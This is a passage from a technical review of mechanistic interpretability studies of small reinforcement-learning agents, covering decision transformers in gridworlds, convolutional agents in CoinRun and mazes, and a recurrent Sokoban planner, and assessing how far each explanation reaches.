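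For the square ahead, the query and key weights come to −0.244 on the object number and −0.217 on the colour number. The value and output weights, measured by their effect on the score for going forward, come to −0.864 and 0.168. Bloom didn't multiply these out for each object, but the same arithmetic as before gives:

| Directly ahead | Pull towards reading the return-to-go | Effect on forward's score when reading the observation |
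|---|---|---|
| Empty square | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

Suppose the return-to-go is 0.9 and a ball is directly ahead. The ball makes Head 1 attend less to the return-to-go and more to the observation. The information it copies from the observation sharply lowers forward's score. Attending less to the return-to-go also weakens the preference for forward, because the return-to-go vector raises forward's score relative to right's. Its dot product with the forward-over-right direction is about 1.13, so a return-to-go of 0.9 would add about 1.0 if the head copied the vector unchanged. The MLP then amplifies the shift away from forward, which helps overcome the embedding's usual bias toward forward.

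The weights also suggest why Head 1 doesn't do this at a return-to-go of −1, although Bloom didn't state the reason explicitly. The return-to-go token is mainly a fixed vector multiplied by the return-to-go, so the first column of the table scales with the return-to-go. At −1 the column's signs flip, and a ball ahead makes the head attend to the return-to-go more instead of less.

The last row is a problem for this account because its weights imply that Head 1 should discourage the agent from entering the goal even more than from hitting an obstacle, yet at 0.9 the agent enters the goal reliably. Bloom noted that Head 1 also inhibits moving into the goal and attributed the agent's goal-seeking to the embedding. But the embedding's contribution from the square ahead is only 1.42. This figure and Head 1's aren't strictly comparable, since one measures forward's score alone and the other measures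 the gap between forward and right. Still, some combination of other squares, Head 0 and the MLP must make up a large difference, and nobody has worked out which. The old defect in the number codes seems to persist in Head 1, while something else in the network compensates for it.

### How much of the network this explains

The study reaches the third of the four levels of explanation for one behaviour. Bloom identified the head that stops the agent from hitting obstacles, Head 1, and gave a plausible reading of the weights that make it do so. The evidence for the second level is weaker. Removing Head 1 makes the agent collide, but Bloom didn't overwrite "obstacle" with "goal" inside the network to test whether the agent would respond as if to a goal. The return-to-go does control behaviour, but the designers built it in for that purpose.

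Even in a network this small, the analysis falls far short of the fourth level. Bloom localised goal avoidance to Head 0 and the MLP but did not explain how their weights produce it. The agent also tends to move around the room clockwise, and both heads and the MLP contribute to this. Bloom suspected that the PPO agent happened to succeed early on by going clockwise, so clockwise routes came to dominate the recordings. If so, the habit originated in the PPO agent's training, and no analysis of the transformer's weights could have revealed that.

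Bloom cautions that the evidence is only "proof of concept", which fits the method. Bloom used ablation and linear attribution while playing the game in an interactive app, which can easily miss counterexamples, and left activation patching for later. In the same post, Bloom concludes that it is possible to "thoroughly understand" a decision transformer in this way, which is hard to reconcile with the gaps the post lists. Bloom is more careful in saying that success on a model with one layer, three actions and no normalisation is only weak evidence about more complicated models.

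The post is even weaker evidence that decision transformers are easier to reverse-engineer than actor-critics, because it has no matching analysis of an actor-critic. The obvious candidate was the PPO agent that produced the recordings. It had solved the same task without memory and might have been just as easy to reverse-engineer.

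## A three-layer decision transformer trained on another agent's recordings

The obstacle-avoiding agent chose its actions without any memory, so studying it couldn't show whether attention makes memory easier to trace. Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, is a three-layer decision transformer for the Memory task, in which the agent has to recall whether it started beside a key or a ball. Bloom described its training and behaviour in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. Bloom and Bailey then found a direction in its embedding that largely controls which way it turns, but they did not work out how the rest of the network uses that direction.

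### The network and its recordings

Each of the three layers has eight attention heads, and the residual stream has 256 dimensions. The context of 26 tokens covers nine time steps of three tokens each, minus the last action, which the network predicts.

The source agent was a convolutional recurrent actor-critic whose design Bloom took from BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions. Once the agent reliably solved the Memory task, Bloom recorded 24,000 episodes. A third used a sampling temperature of 1, which is the agent's normal behaviour, and the rest used 5. The temperature divides every action score before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes the agent more erratic. If forward scores 5 points more than drop, the agent is 148 times as likely to choose forward as drop at temperature 1, but only 2.7 times as likely at temperature 5. The erratic episodes included failures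 and some recoveries from mistakes, which the transformer could learn from.

With a return-to-go of 0.9, MemoryDT walks down the corridor, turns to the matching object and steps towards it. With a return-to-go of 0, it goes to the other object. Like the obstacle-avoiding agent, it learned to distinguish success from failure but not how the return depends on the time taken.

### Objects as ready-made features

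The embedding has one learned vector for each property at each square of the agent's view. An observation token is the sum of the vectors for the properties that are present. Suppose an episode starts beside a key, with another key at the far end on the left and a ball on the right. Counting columns from the left and rows from the top, the first observation token is

e(key at 2,6) + e(key at 1,2) + e(ball at 5,2) + the vectors for walls, colours and so on.

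The network therefore starts with a direction that represents "key at this square", whereas an agent that reads pixels would have to learn one. Bloom and Bailey chose gridworlds partly to avoid training convolutional layers to learn such directions.

However, this embedding contains no information about which squares are neighbours, or that a key at one square is the same kind of thing as a key at another. The two vectors start out unrelated, and the transformer has to learn from examples that both represent keys, whereas a convolutional channel has this built in.

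The choice of tokens also affects what attention maps can show. In *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, Moodley, Thambi and colleagues (2024) worked with a first-person shooter in which the player can turn, move, sidestep and attack at once. A standard decision transformer encodes all four choices in one token. They gave each choice its own token, so that a head could attend to the attack separately. But they also mixed the preceding image into every action token, and this was the change that improved performance. A head that attends to the attack token may therefore be picking up information from the image instead of the attack.

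### A direction for the first object

Bloom and Bailey compared the embedding vectors for keys and balls and found clusters that made sense only given where the agent might be standing. One cluster contained the squares where the first object can appear, whether beside the agent at the start, in view after an early turn, or in the distance when the agent looks back from the junction.

They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the vectors for keys and balls at four of these squares. Two directions accounted for 85% of the variation. The first alone accounted for about 60% and separated keys from balls regardless of the square, with keys on one side of zero and balls on the other. They called it the instruction feature, since the first object indicates where the agent should go. They couldn't confidently interpret the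 second.

Taking the dot product of the instruction feature with every embedding vector and arranging the results by square produced a map much like one for a convolutional channel. This was possible because the embedding weights preserve the layout of squares, which is lost in the residual stream.

The map led to the prediction that if the network adds up the evidence for "key" and "ball" along one direction, two false balls should outweigh a real key. Bloom and Bailey left the key in the first observation and added the vectors for a ball at (0,5) and another at (4,2), a combination that never occurs in the recordings. They then measured the change in the gap between the scores for left and right at the junction, using the same scale as in activation patching, where 1 is the effect of replacing the key with a ball.

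Over eight combinations of first object, target layout and return-to-go, most pairs of decoys scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and the best scored 0.92. Single decoys were less predictable, with one decoy having roughly half the effect of the pair in about half the cases but almost none in others. For example, with a ball as the first object and a return-to-go of 0, a false key at (0,5) had 43% of the pair's effect in one layout, while a false key at (4,2) had 3%.

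The embedding is exactly additive, so the uneven effects must come partly from differences between the decoys' vectors and partly from how later layers process the sum. Bloom and Bailey found signs of the second cause. As the observation moved along the instruction feature, the gap between left and right changed steadily in some scenarios and abruptly in others. Two decoys also moved the observation less far along this feature than a real swap did, which may be why the decoys fell short of 1.

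The decoys could still have worked through some other property of their vectors. To rule this out, Bloom and Bailey changed the observation's position along the instruction feature directly, without adding any objects. The gap responded much as it had to the decoys. They gave no numerical measure of the match, but the result is good evidence for the second level of explanation, control of behaviour by editing a representation. The one-layer study provided no comparable evidence.

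The decoys also worked on a second transformer with a different kind of feed-forward layer, sometimes better than a real swap did. So the instruction feature is probably not an accident of one training run. But the second model was trained on the same recordings and was otherwise very similar, so the result is only weak evidence about other kinds of agent.

### An incomplete XOR

The correct turn depends on whether the first object is a key and whether the key at the junction is on the right. The agent should go left if exactly one of these is true, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. No linear classifier can compute XOR, so the additive embedding can't solve the task by itself, and the later layers have to combine the two facts.

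MemoryDT does this in only three of the four cases when the return-to-go is high:

| First object | On the left | On the right | Correct turn | MemoryDT at about 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | Left | Undecided |
| Key | Ball | Key | Right | Right |
| Ball | Key | Ball | Right | Right |
| Ball | Ball | Key | Left | Left |

In the first case, if the agent always takes its most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the original key back into view. It then turns right a third time to face the matching key and collects the reward. In the same situation with the return-to-go at 0, it turns right towards the ball 88% of the time. The information it needs to tell the two objects apart is therefore available at the junction, but at a high return-to-go the network doesn't use it to turn left. Bloom and Bailey found the same gap when they reversed the instruction feature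 inside the network. This usually reversed the preferred turn, but not in this layout at a high return-to-go. They left explaining this to future work.

### Patching one observation and patching every return

Bloom used this exceptional case to try activation patching. Replacing the first key with a ball changed the gap between left and right from −0.066, nearly neutral, to −8.275, a strong preference for right. Patching showed that the object's identity passes directly from the first observation token to the newest one, where the network chooses its action. The token sequence helps here, as its advocates expected, because the two runs differ at a single token.

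The return-to-go was harder to trace. In the Memory task, no reward arrives until the episode ends, so the return-to-go is the same at every step. Changing it at only one step would produce a sequence that never occurs in the recordings, so Bloom changed it at every step, which moved the gap from −0.066 to −5.096. But the information could then have come from any of the copies, so a token's position no longer helps to identify the information's route.

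Patching the output of the middle layer's MLP restored 0.87 of the difference, while patching the last layer's restored nothing. Bloom called this "weird" and wondered if it was a mistake. Both results can be right if the middle MLP affects the action scores directly or through the last layer's attention heads. Path patching could have distinguished these routes, and Bloom planned to use it.

Bloom probably swapped the labels for these runs. Bloom gives the return-to-go as 0 in the almost neutral run and 0.9 in the run with a strong preference for right, but describes the agent as undecided at 0.9 and heading for the ball on the right at 0. The error would not change where the information travels, but it would change which behaviour the patch explains.

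### Behaviour inherited from the recordings

MemoryDT sometimes assigns noticeable probability to actions that do nothing useful in this task, such as dropping an object or declaring the task done. This behavior comes from the source agent's training with PPO, which usually includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out to encourage exploration. According to Bloom, the source agent learned to collect this bonus by taking useless actions that barely reduced its future reward. Sampling at temperature 5 then made those actions more common in the recordings.

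The transformer wasn't trained with an entropy bonus, so we can't tell from its weights alone where these actions came from. The same is probably true of the obstacle-avoiding agent's clockwise habit.

Other behaviour comes from how Bloom mixed the recordings. Most failures came from the erratic sampler, so a return-to-go of 0 implies that the episode probably came from that sampler. At 0, MemoryDT spreads its probability over many more actions, especially once it has left its usual route. Useless actions such as "done" get some probability at 0 but never at 0.9. An unexpected move can have a similar effect, because it also suggests that the episode came from the erratic sampler.

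Training on another agent's recordings complicates any account of MemoryDT's goals. At a return-to-go of 0, MemoryDT walks to the wrong object as if it were trying to fail. The source agent had learned to succeed, and it failed at high temperature because of the added noise. The apparent goal of failing arose when the transformer learned from episodes sorted by outcome.

It may also have produced mechanisms that the source agent lacks. In one first-layer head, Bloom saw action tokens attending to earlier actions, and suspected that the network used them during training to infer which of the two samplers it was imitating. The source agent never had to infer this. Bloom didn't test the idea, but it shows how a head could be correctly explained by the dataset's design.

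### Whether the imitator explains the source agent

Two networks can choose the same actions using different computations. MemoryDT and its source agent must differ in at least one way, because the source agent stores the first object's identity in a recurrent vector, while MemoryDT retrieves it with attention. They might still share other features, such as a representation of the first object that stays the same whichever square the agent sees it from.

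The closest evidence comes from language models. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a model with half as many layers that was trained to match GPT-2's outputs. They used ablation and path patching to identify the components that mattered in each model for continuing a series of numbers. DistilGPT2 had combined some functions, dropped others and relied more heavily on fewer components. It had no counterpart to an early attention head in GPT-2 that attends to previous numbers in the series. Haskins and Adams saw similar changes in two other pairs of models.

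The copy also had less capacity than the original, which may account for some of these changes. But in other respects DistilGPT2 was more likely than MemoryDT to reproduce its teacher's mechanisms. It had the same type of architecture as its teacher and learned from the teacher's full output probabilities, whereas MemoryDT learned from sampled actions, most of them distorted by a high temperature. The changes therefore count against Nanda's suggestion of reverse-engineering a cleaner copy of an agent, at least when the aim is to understand the original. They matter much less if people will use the copy itself.

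*What Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* proposes that a student is a good stand-in if it responds as the teacher does when someone changes the underlying properties of the data. Training methods that matched more than the outputs brought students closer to this standard but did not transfer the mechanisms perfectly. Bloom and Bailey's decoys would have been a convenient test of this, but they reported trying them only on a second transformer, not on the source agent. If the source agent had ignored two false balls, the weakness would have come from the imitation. Bloom had also planned to compare the two agents' action preferences and to study a behavioural clone, a transformer trained on the same kind of recordings without the return-to-go.

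### The missing circuit account

In the first post, Bloom promised a mechanistic explanation of all the agent's main behaviours. In the comments on the second post, Bloom said that the work "treats circuits like a black-box". The instruction feature explains what enters the first layer, but not how the heads and MLPs turn it into an action.

Bloom gave the reason in a later progress report on Manifund, a platform for funding individual projects. Before finding the instruction feature, Bloom and Bailey had tried methods for finding circuits and got "several negative results". Bloom blamed these partly on processing that was spread over many components and partly on mistaken expectations about superposition, the storage of several features in shared dimensions. MemoryDT had plenty of room to store its features separately but still used superposition extensively. Bloom then moved to sparse autoencoders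 for language models, and nobody seems to have published a circuit-level account of MemoryDT since.

Newer software would make another attempt easier. *DT-Circuits* (sadhumitha-s, 2026) is a toolkit for decision transformers with direct logit attribution, path patching, sparse autoencoders and an automated search for circuits. Its published description covers what the tools do but includes no findings about any agent.

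### Other small transformers

Researchers have explained more of the weights in a transformer that solves mazes from a written description. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studied models whose input lists every open connection between two squares as a pair of coordinate tokens followed by a semicolon. The models then write out the shortest path. The better of the two six-layer models solved 96.6% of mazes.

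At each semicolon, some first-layer heads attend one or three tokens back, to one of the two squares just named. Their value and output weights copy that square's coordinates to the semicolon token, which then represents the connection between the two squares. Spies and colleagues separately trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and found features for individual connections. In the better model, these features agreed closely with the vectors predicted from the heads' weights. Switching a feature on or off could make the network draw a path for a different maze, although switching features on worked better. This reaches the third level for how the network builds its map, but how it finds a path through the map remains unexplained.

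A small design choice, the type of position encoding, changed how the models represented connections. The model with learned position vectors used two features for each connection, one specific to that connection and one for semicolons in general. The model with rotary position encoding used only one. Spies and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to edit such maps with linear probes failed because a single probe direction also disturbed the general feature.

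These mazes come with a complete description and no history of actions. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) instead gave a three-layer transformer recorded exploration of an unfamiliar gridworld or branching maze and trained it to predict the best action from a given square. After finding the reward once in a new gridworld, it performed almost as well as it ever would. Fang and Rajan found that it computed intermediate results while reading the history, stored them in the tokens for past steps and retrieved them when choosing an action. This differs from both standard strategies, which are to learn action values gradually or to plan with a model of the environment. When an attention map points to an old step, the transformer may therefore be retrieving a conclusion it stored there rather than the original observation.

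The transformer in that study was trained on optimal actions, which avoids the quirks of a source agent. Another way to avoid them is to train the transformer online. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a six-layer transformer that plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which a player sorts shapes into four buckets and must infer the rule from which moves the game accepts. The agent first imitated successful moves from a scripted program and then improved through online actor-critic training, so it is both a transformer and an actor-critic.

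The agent typically tried one of two possible rules and switched if the game rejected its move. Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations at the moments of choice, and selected features that were at least 80% precise for a given shape or bucket. For the chosen bucket, at least one such feature was active in every relevant decision, but as a group these features were right only 51% of the time they were active. For the chosen shape, at least one feature was active in 79% of decisions, and the features were right 72% of the time.

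These figures are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the concepts are parts of the action the agent is about to take, which its activations have to encode somehow, and the autoencoder's training explicitly favoured features that predict the agent's action scores. Tan and colleagues did not edit any feature to see if the behaviour changed, so the study stays at the first level.

The most complete explanation of a small transformer is of one whose creators chose in advance the algorithm it would learn. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, trained a single layer of linear attention, which has no softmax, to carry out one step of SARSA. This standard algorithm estimates the value of an action as w · φ, where φ is a vector describing the situation and action and w is a vector of weights. Each token holds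 one step's φ, the next step's φ′ multiplied by the discount γ, and the reward r. The final token holds the current w.

Liang and Lai first worked out by hand which attention weights would do the job. The query and key weights compare each step with the final token and give it the score

δ = r + γ w · φ′ − w · φ,

which is the amount by which the step turned out better than w had predicted. The value and output weights copy αφ from that step, where α is the learning rate. Averaged over n steps, the layer therefore adds (α/n) Σ δφ to w, which is exactly the SARSA update. After training on 5,000 random environments, the learned weights had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with this construction, and the network performed almost identically to the algorithm in 100 new environments.

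This reaches the fourth level, but under very favourable conditions. Liang and Lai trained the network to reproduce this update and initialized the unneeded weights to zero. The network outputs new values for w, and a separate rule uses them to choose actions. A version with one ordinary softmax head did not match the algorithm. In a related experiment with an actor-critic update, the network recovered the exact rule only when the input contained one of the rule's harder terms.

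## Convolutional actor-critics that play CoinRun and solve mazes

*Understanding RL Vision* examined a convolutional actor-critic that plays the video game CoinRun, well before Turner complained that the maze agent had "no linearity". Hilton and colleagues identified objects that the CoinRun agent detects, then made it partly blind to some of them by changing its weights. Turner's group later redirected the maze agent by changing a single number inside it. Both studies reached the second level of explanation, control by editing a representation, which is also as far as Bloom and Bailey got with MemoryDT. Neither study explains the weights that compute the representation.

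### Finding objects in the CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past saws, moving enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so the agent can't rely on a memorised route. The agent sees one 64 × 64 image at a time and has no memory. After about two billion steps of training with PPO, it failed about one level in 200.

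Hilton and colleagues focused on the third of the network's five convolutional layers because they found features in the other layers much harder to interpret. They used integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel at each position contributed to the value estimate, which produced too many numbers to read. They collected these contributions from a few thousand game images in a table, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every row as a sum of a few fixed patterns without using negative numbers. Since contributions can be negative, they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

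Each pattern is a weighted group of channels. Hilton's group labelled each pattern by looking at the image patches that activated it most, and found features for coins, saws and enemies moving left, among others. Factorising the contributions usually picked out more important features than factorising the activations, because a channel can respond strongly to something that hardly affects the value.

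Another common way to label a feature is to synthesise an image that activates it as strongly as possible. This works well on networks trained on photographs, but on the CoinRun agent it produced only clouds of colour. Hilton's group suspected that the agent recognises objects by small configurations of pixels, a shortcut that works on game images but gives unpredictable results on other images.

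### What the value output reveals

The coin is the only source of reward, so the value output estimates the chance of completing the level, reduced slightly for delay. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a guaranteed success 100 steps away has a value of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

Hilton's group used this output to find mistakes by searching for steps where events turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. At one step, the value jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a saw. Both errors lasted a single step and didn't affect the agent's behaviour. Bloom's decision transformers have no comparable output, because the user supplies their return-to-go.

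The contributions to the value are sometimes hard to interpret, though. The saw feature sometimes contributed positively at one position and negatively at the next. Hilton's group thought correlations between objects might be responsible. If a coin and a long wall always appear together and should together raise the value by 2%, the network can predict equally well by adding 1% for each or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall.

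In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents with the coin in its usual place, by the wall at the end of the level, and then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. Hilton's published model also ran past misplaced coins, although that test used a slightly different version of the game that didn't display the player's speed. Finding a feature that detects coins and raises the value estimate during normal play is therefore not enough to show that the agent is pursuing coins.

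The policy can also pursue something other than what the value output rates highly. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable and found that the value peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually is. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas a policy pursuing that high-value spot would have made it stop there or come back. The value output is therefore useful for reading what the network predicts, but it doesn't reliably show what the policy pursues.

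### Blinding the agent to saws

To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights. If v is the direction in channel space that represents saws, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / |v|²

removes the part of any activation that lies along v. Multiplying the next layer's weights by P makes that layer ignore the saw feature. They did the same for enemies moving left and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each version failed, by cause:

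| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits were well targeted. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right may not be a side effect, since enemies can turn around. But the edits only partly blinded the agent. Removing the saw feature raised saw failures by 12.4 percentage points, about 39% of the 31.8-point rise when the saws were invisible. Repeating the procedure brought this to around 50% at most before other abilities suffered, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws.

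This is good evidence for the second level, and unlike Bloom's one-layer study, it includes a measure of how much is missing. Hilton's group did not trace how the first two layers detect a saw or how the later layers turn the detection into a jump. They thought the early features were mostly memorised colour configurations and the late ones were hard-to-decipher mixtures of objects.

### Do varied levels make features interpretable?

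The layer that Hilton's group could interpret represents objects and their locations, which the level generator also randomises. This led them to the diversity hypothesis: a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level, such as that of objects, when, and only when, its training data vary enough at that level. With too little variety, a network can memorise instead of learning features that generalise.

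They tested this by training two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable. Averaging their published figures gives:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
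| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The agents trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained, using irrelevant background objects as cues. The overall trend is strong, but the judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on from graphs of its value function, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton's group called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

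If it is right, the variety of training levels could matter as much as the architecture. The maze agent trained on 100,000 mazes, whereas MemoryDT trained on recordings of four versions of one corridor, so comparing the two favours the actor-critic in this respect.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In the maze task, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, each with a different limit on how far the cheese could be from the top right corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, by Ulisse Mini, Turner and others, examines the network trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

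Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the choice without examining the network's internals. They used three distances, two of them measured from the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. These predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese still mattered after they accounted for the number of steps. An agent that only minimised its travel time would ignore that distance, so this agent seems to be drawn to the cheese partly because the cheese is near it in the image.

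Mini's group then looked at the network's activations after the eighth of its 15 convolutional layers. There are 32,768 activations at this layer, arranged in 128 channels that are each a 16 × 16 map. Because convolutional channels are laid out spatially, they could inspect the maps by eye, and they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was.

To test the eleven channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most probable action at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases, across 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11% of cases. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, that 11% should be close to zero.

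A control experiment points the same way. Mini's group measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels. But 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place, so these channels probably carry other information too. Mini et al. acknowledged that the result was weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's location. They suggested that they might have favoured channels that strongly influence the agent's actions when selecting which to study.

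### Steering with one number

The most striking result came from a single activation. Mini's group set one position in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities p of the correct actions along the only direct route to the target:

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

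In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this probability averaged 0.647 per step over all target squares when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set the target position to +1.0 in all eleven channels. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. The agent can recover from a wrong move, so these are not success rates, but they show that control was far from complete. Targets far from the agent's usual route to the top right corner were especially hard to reach.

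Mini's group also steered the agent by combining activations from different runs. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the agent's activations during a run, the agent often behaved as if the cheese were not there. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away. The cheese vector therefore seems to represent cheese at a particular place, not a general desire for cheese that a researcher can increase or decrease.

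### What the missing sum cost

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not identified.

In a transformer, direct logit attribution would show which components' direct contributions changed when the cheese moved, including components whose activations looked nothing like a map of the cheese. In the maze agent, seven more convolutional layers, with ReLUs and pooling in between, separate the eleven channels from the action scores. Mini's group therefore had no exact total against which to check how much of the cheese's influence they had found, and could discover that they had missed some of it only by comparing behaviour.

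This probably isn't the whole explanation. Integrated gradients could have divided the gap among all 128 channels, as Hilton's group did for the value in CoinRun, although the result would have depended on the baseline. The network's redundancy also makes its mechanisms hard to find, and transformers can be redundant too. Although MemoryDT had a running sum, Bloom and Bailey failed to find its circuits, partly because its computation was spread across many components.

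The study also does not explain how the weights in the first eight layers compute channel 55, or how those in the last seven turn a location into a direction of travel. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the same kind of maze network, starting from the first layer. They treated the activations of all channels at each position as a point and grouped similar points. In the first layer, the groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight passages and corners. Each type of corner formed exactly four groups, perhaps because a 3 × 3 detector can register a corner from four positions. They could only partly interpret the second layer, and could not interpret the layer that contains channel 55.

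Oozeer and colleagues got closer to explaining weights in the maze agent they had rebuilt without ReLUs. They trained a linear probe to detect cheese at one particular square, then calculated which filters in the preceding layer contribute to the probe's main direction. One filter responds most strongly to cheese but also to other patterns, and a second suppresses those other patterns, so together they detect cheese. However, the main direction accounts for only 30% of the variation in the probe's weights, and it takes 16 directions to account for 90%. The agent is also redundant, since it still solved mazes, though more slowly, after the researchers removed its entire last convolutional layer. Taufeeque and colleagues explained kernels that connect channels in their recurrent Sokoban player without having to rebuild the network.

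### Saliency maps and more recent methods

Saliency maps are the usual way to explain an agent that plays from images. They highlight the parts of the image that most affect an output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims about agents, all based on these maps. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

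Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations themselves on convolutional actor-critics that play Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a saliency map that highlights a gap in the bricks suggests that the agent is aiming for it. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably move with the gap. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Different alterations to the score made the agent play worse by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them.

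Trim and Grayston give an example of both uses. Their maps of the maze agent suggested that it might treat the top right corner as an intermediate goal on the way to the cheese. They tested this by starting the agent in that corner with the cheese to the left, and it moved left with a probability below 10%. The attributions in the CoinRun study are closely related to saliency maps, but the study also edited the network's weights, which is the kind of test that most of the 46 claims lacked.

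More recent studies often explain these agents without analysing their weights. Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, used saliency methods to compare five agents, including a PPO agent and one with a transformer, by how widely their focus spreads over the image and how quickly it changes. These measures describe which parts of the image an agent is sensitive to, but not what it computes from them.

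*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reduces Atari images to 16 features with a convolutional network. It calculates each feature's contribution to the agent's decisions, averaged over the orders in which the features could be added, and builds a simpler policy from the results. *ReShap* (2026) fits decision trees and regressions to similar features. A person can follow the resulting rules, but the rules take their inputs from a convolutional network that nobody has explained.

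Other researchers change the agent to make it easier to understand. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, encouraged sparse, local connections during training, which led networks to form separate functional modules. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, added a component that groups inputs by meaning as the agent learns. Like Bloom's removal of layer normalisation, these methods require control over training, so they can't be applied to a network someone else has already trained.

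## A recurrent actor-critic that plans in Sokoban

Researchers have explained more of a recurrent actor-critic that plays the puzzle game Sokoban than of either of Bloom's decision transformers. They located its plans, changed them, and traced many of the weights that start, extend and discard them. In the convolutional actor-critics that play CoinRun and solve mazes, they explained only a few features. The Sokoban network is the strongest evidence against the idea that a token sequence makes an agent easier to reverse-engineer.

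### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner without a target stays there and the level is lost. The game is a common test of planning because one early mistake can ruin a level. The agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for removing a box from a target and 0.1 for every step.

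In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in planner. They designed the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) from fairly standard parts. An LSTM is a recurrent layer whose gates control what it stores and outputs. In a ConvLSTM, the state is a stack of maps and the connections are convolutions. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each. It runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, so nine layers of computation precede each move.

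Each layer keeps two states, c and h, and updates them at every tick:

c = f × (previous c) + i × j

h = o × tanh(c)

The gates f, i, j and o each have one value per channel and square. Each layer computes these values with convolutions over the encoded board, the h of the layer below and its own previous h. After the third tick, a small fully connected network turns the top layer's h into four action scores and a value estimate.

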